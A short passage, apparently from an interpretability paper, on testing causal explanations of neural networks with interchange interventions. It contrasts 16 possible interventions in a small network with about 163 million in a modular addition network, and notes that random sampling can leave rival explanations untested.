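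A researcher's interests therefore affect which capacity she explains, which inputs she includes and how much detail she wants, but not what happens when she sets h1 to 0. She can still test explanations that disagree about that result, but it is hard to know which changes to try. Network A allows only 16 interchange interventions on h2, but the modular addition network allows about 163 million on any one of its variables, because each of the 12,769 pairs can supply a value for every other pair. Researchers usually test a random sample, so two explanations can agree on every test and still disagree about an untested case.
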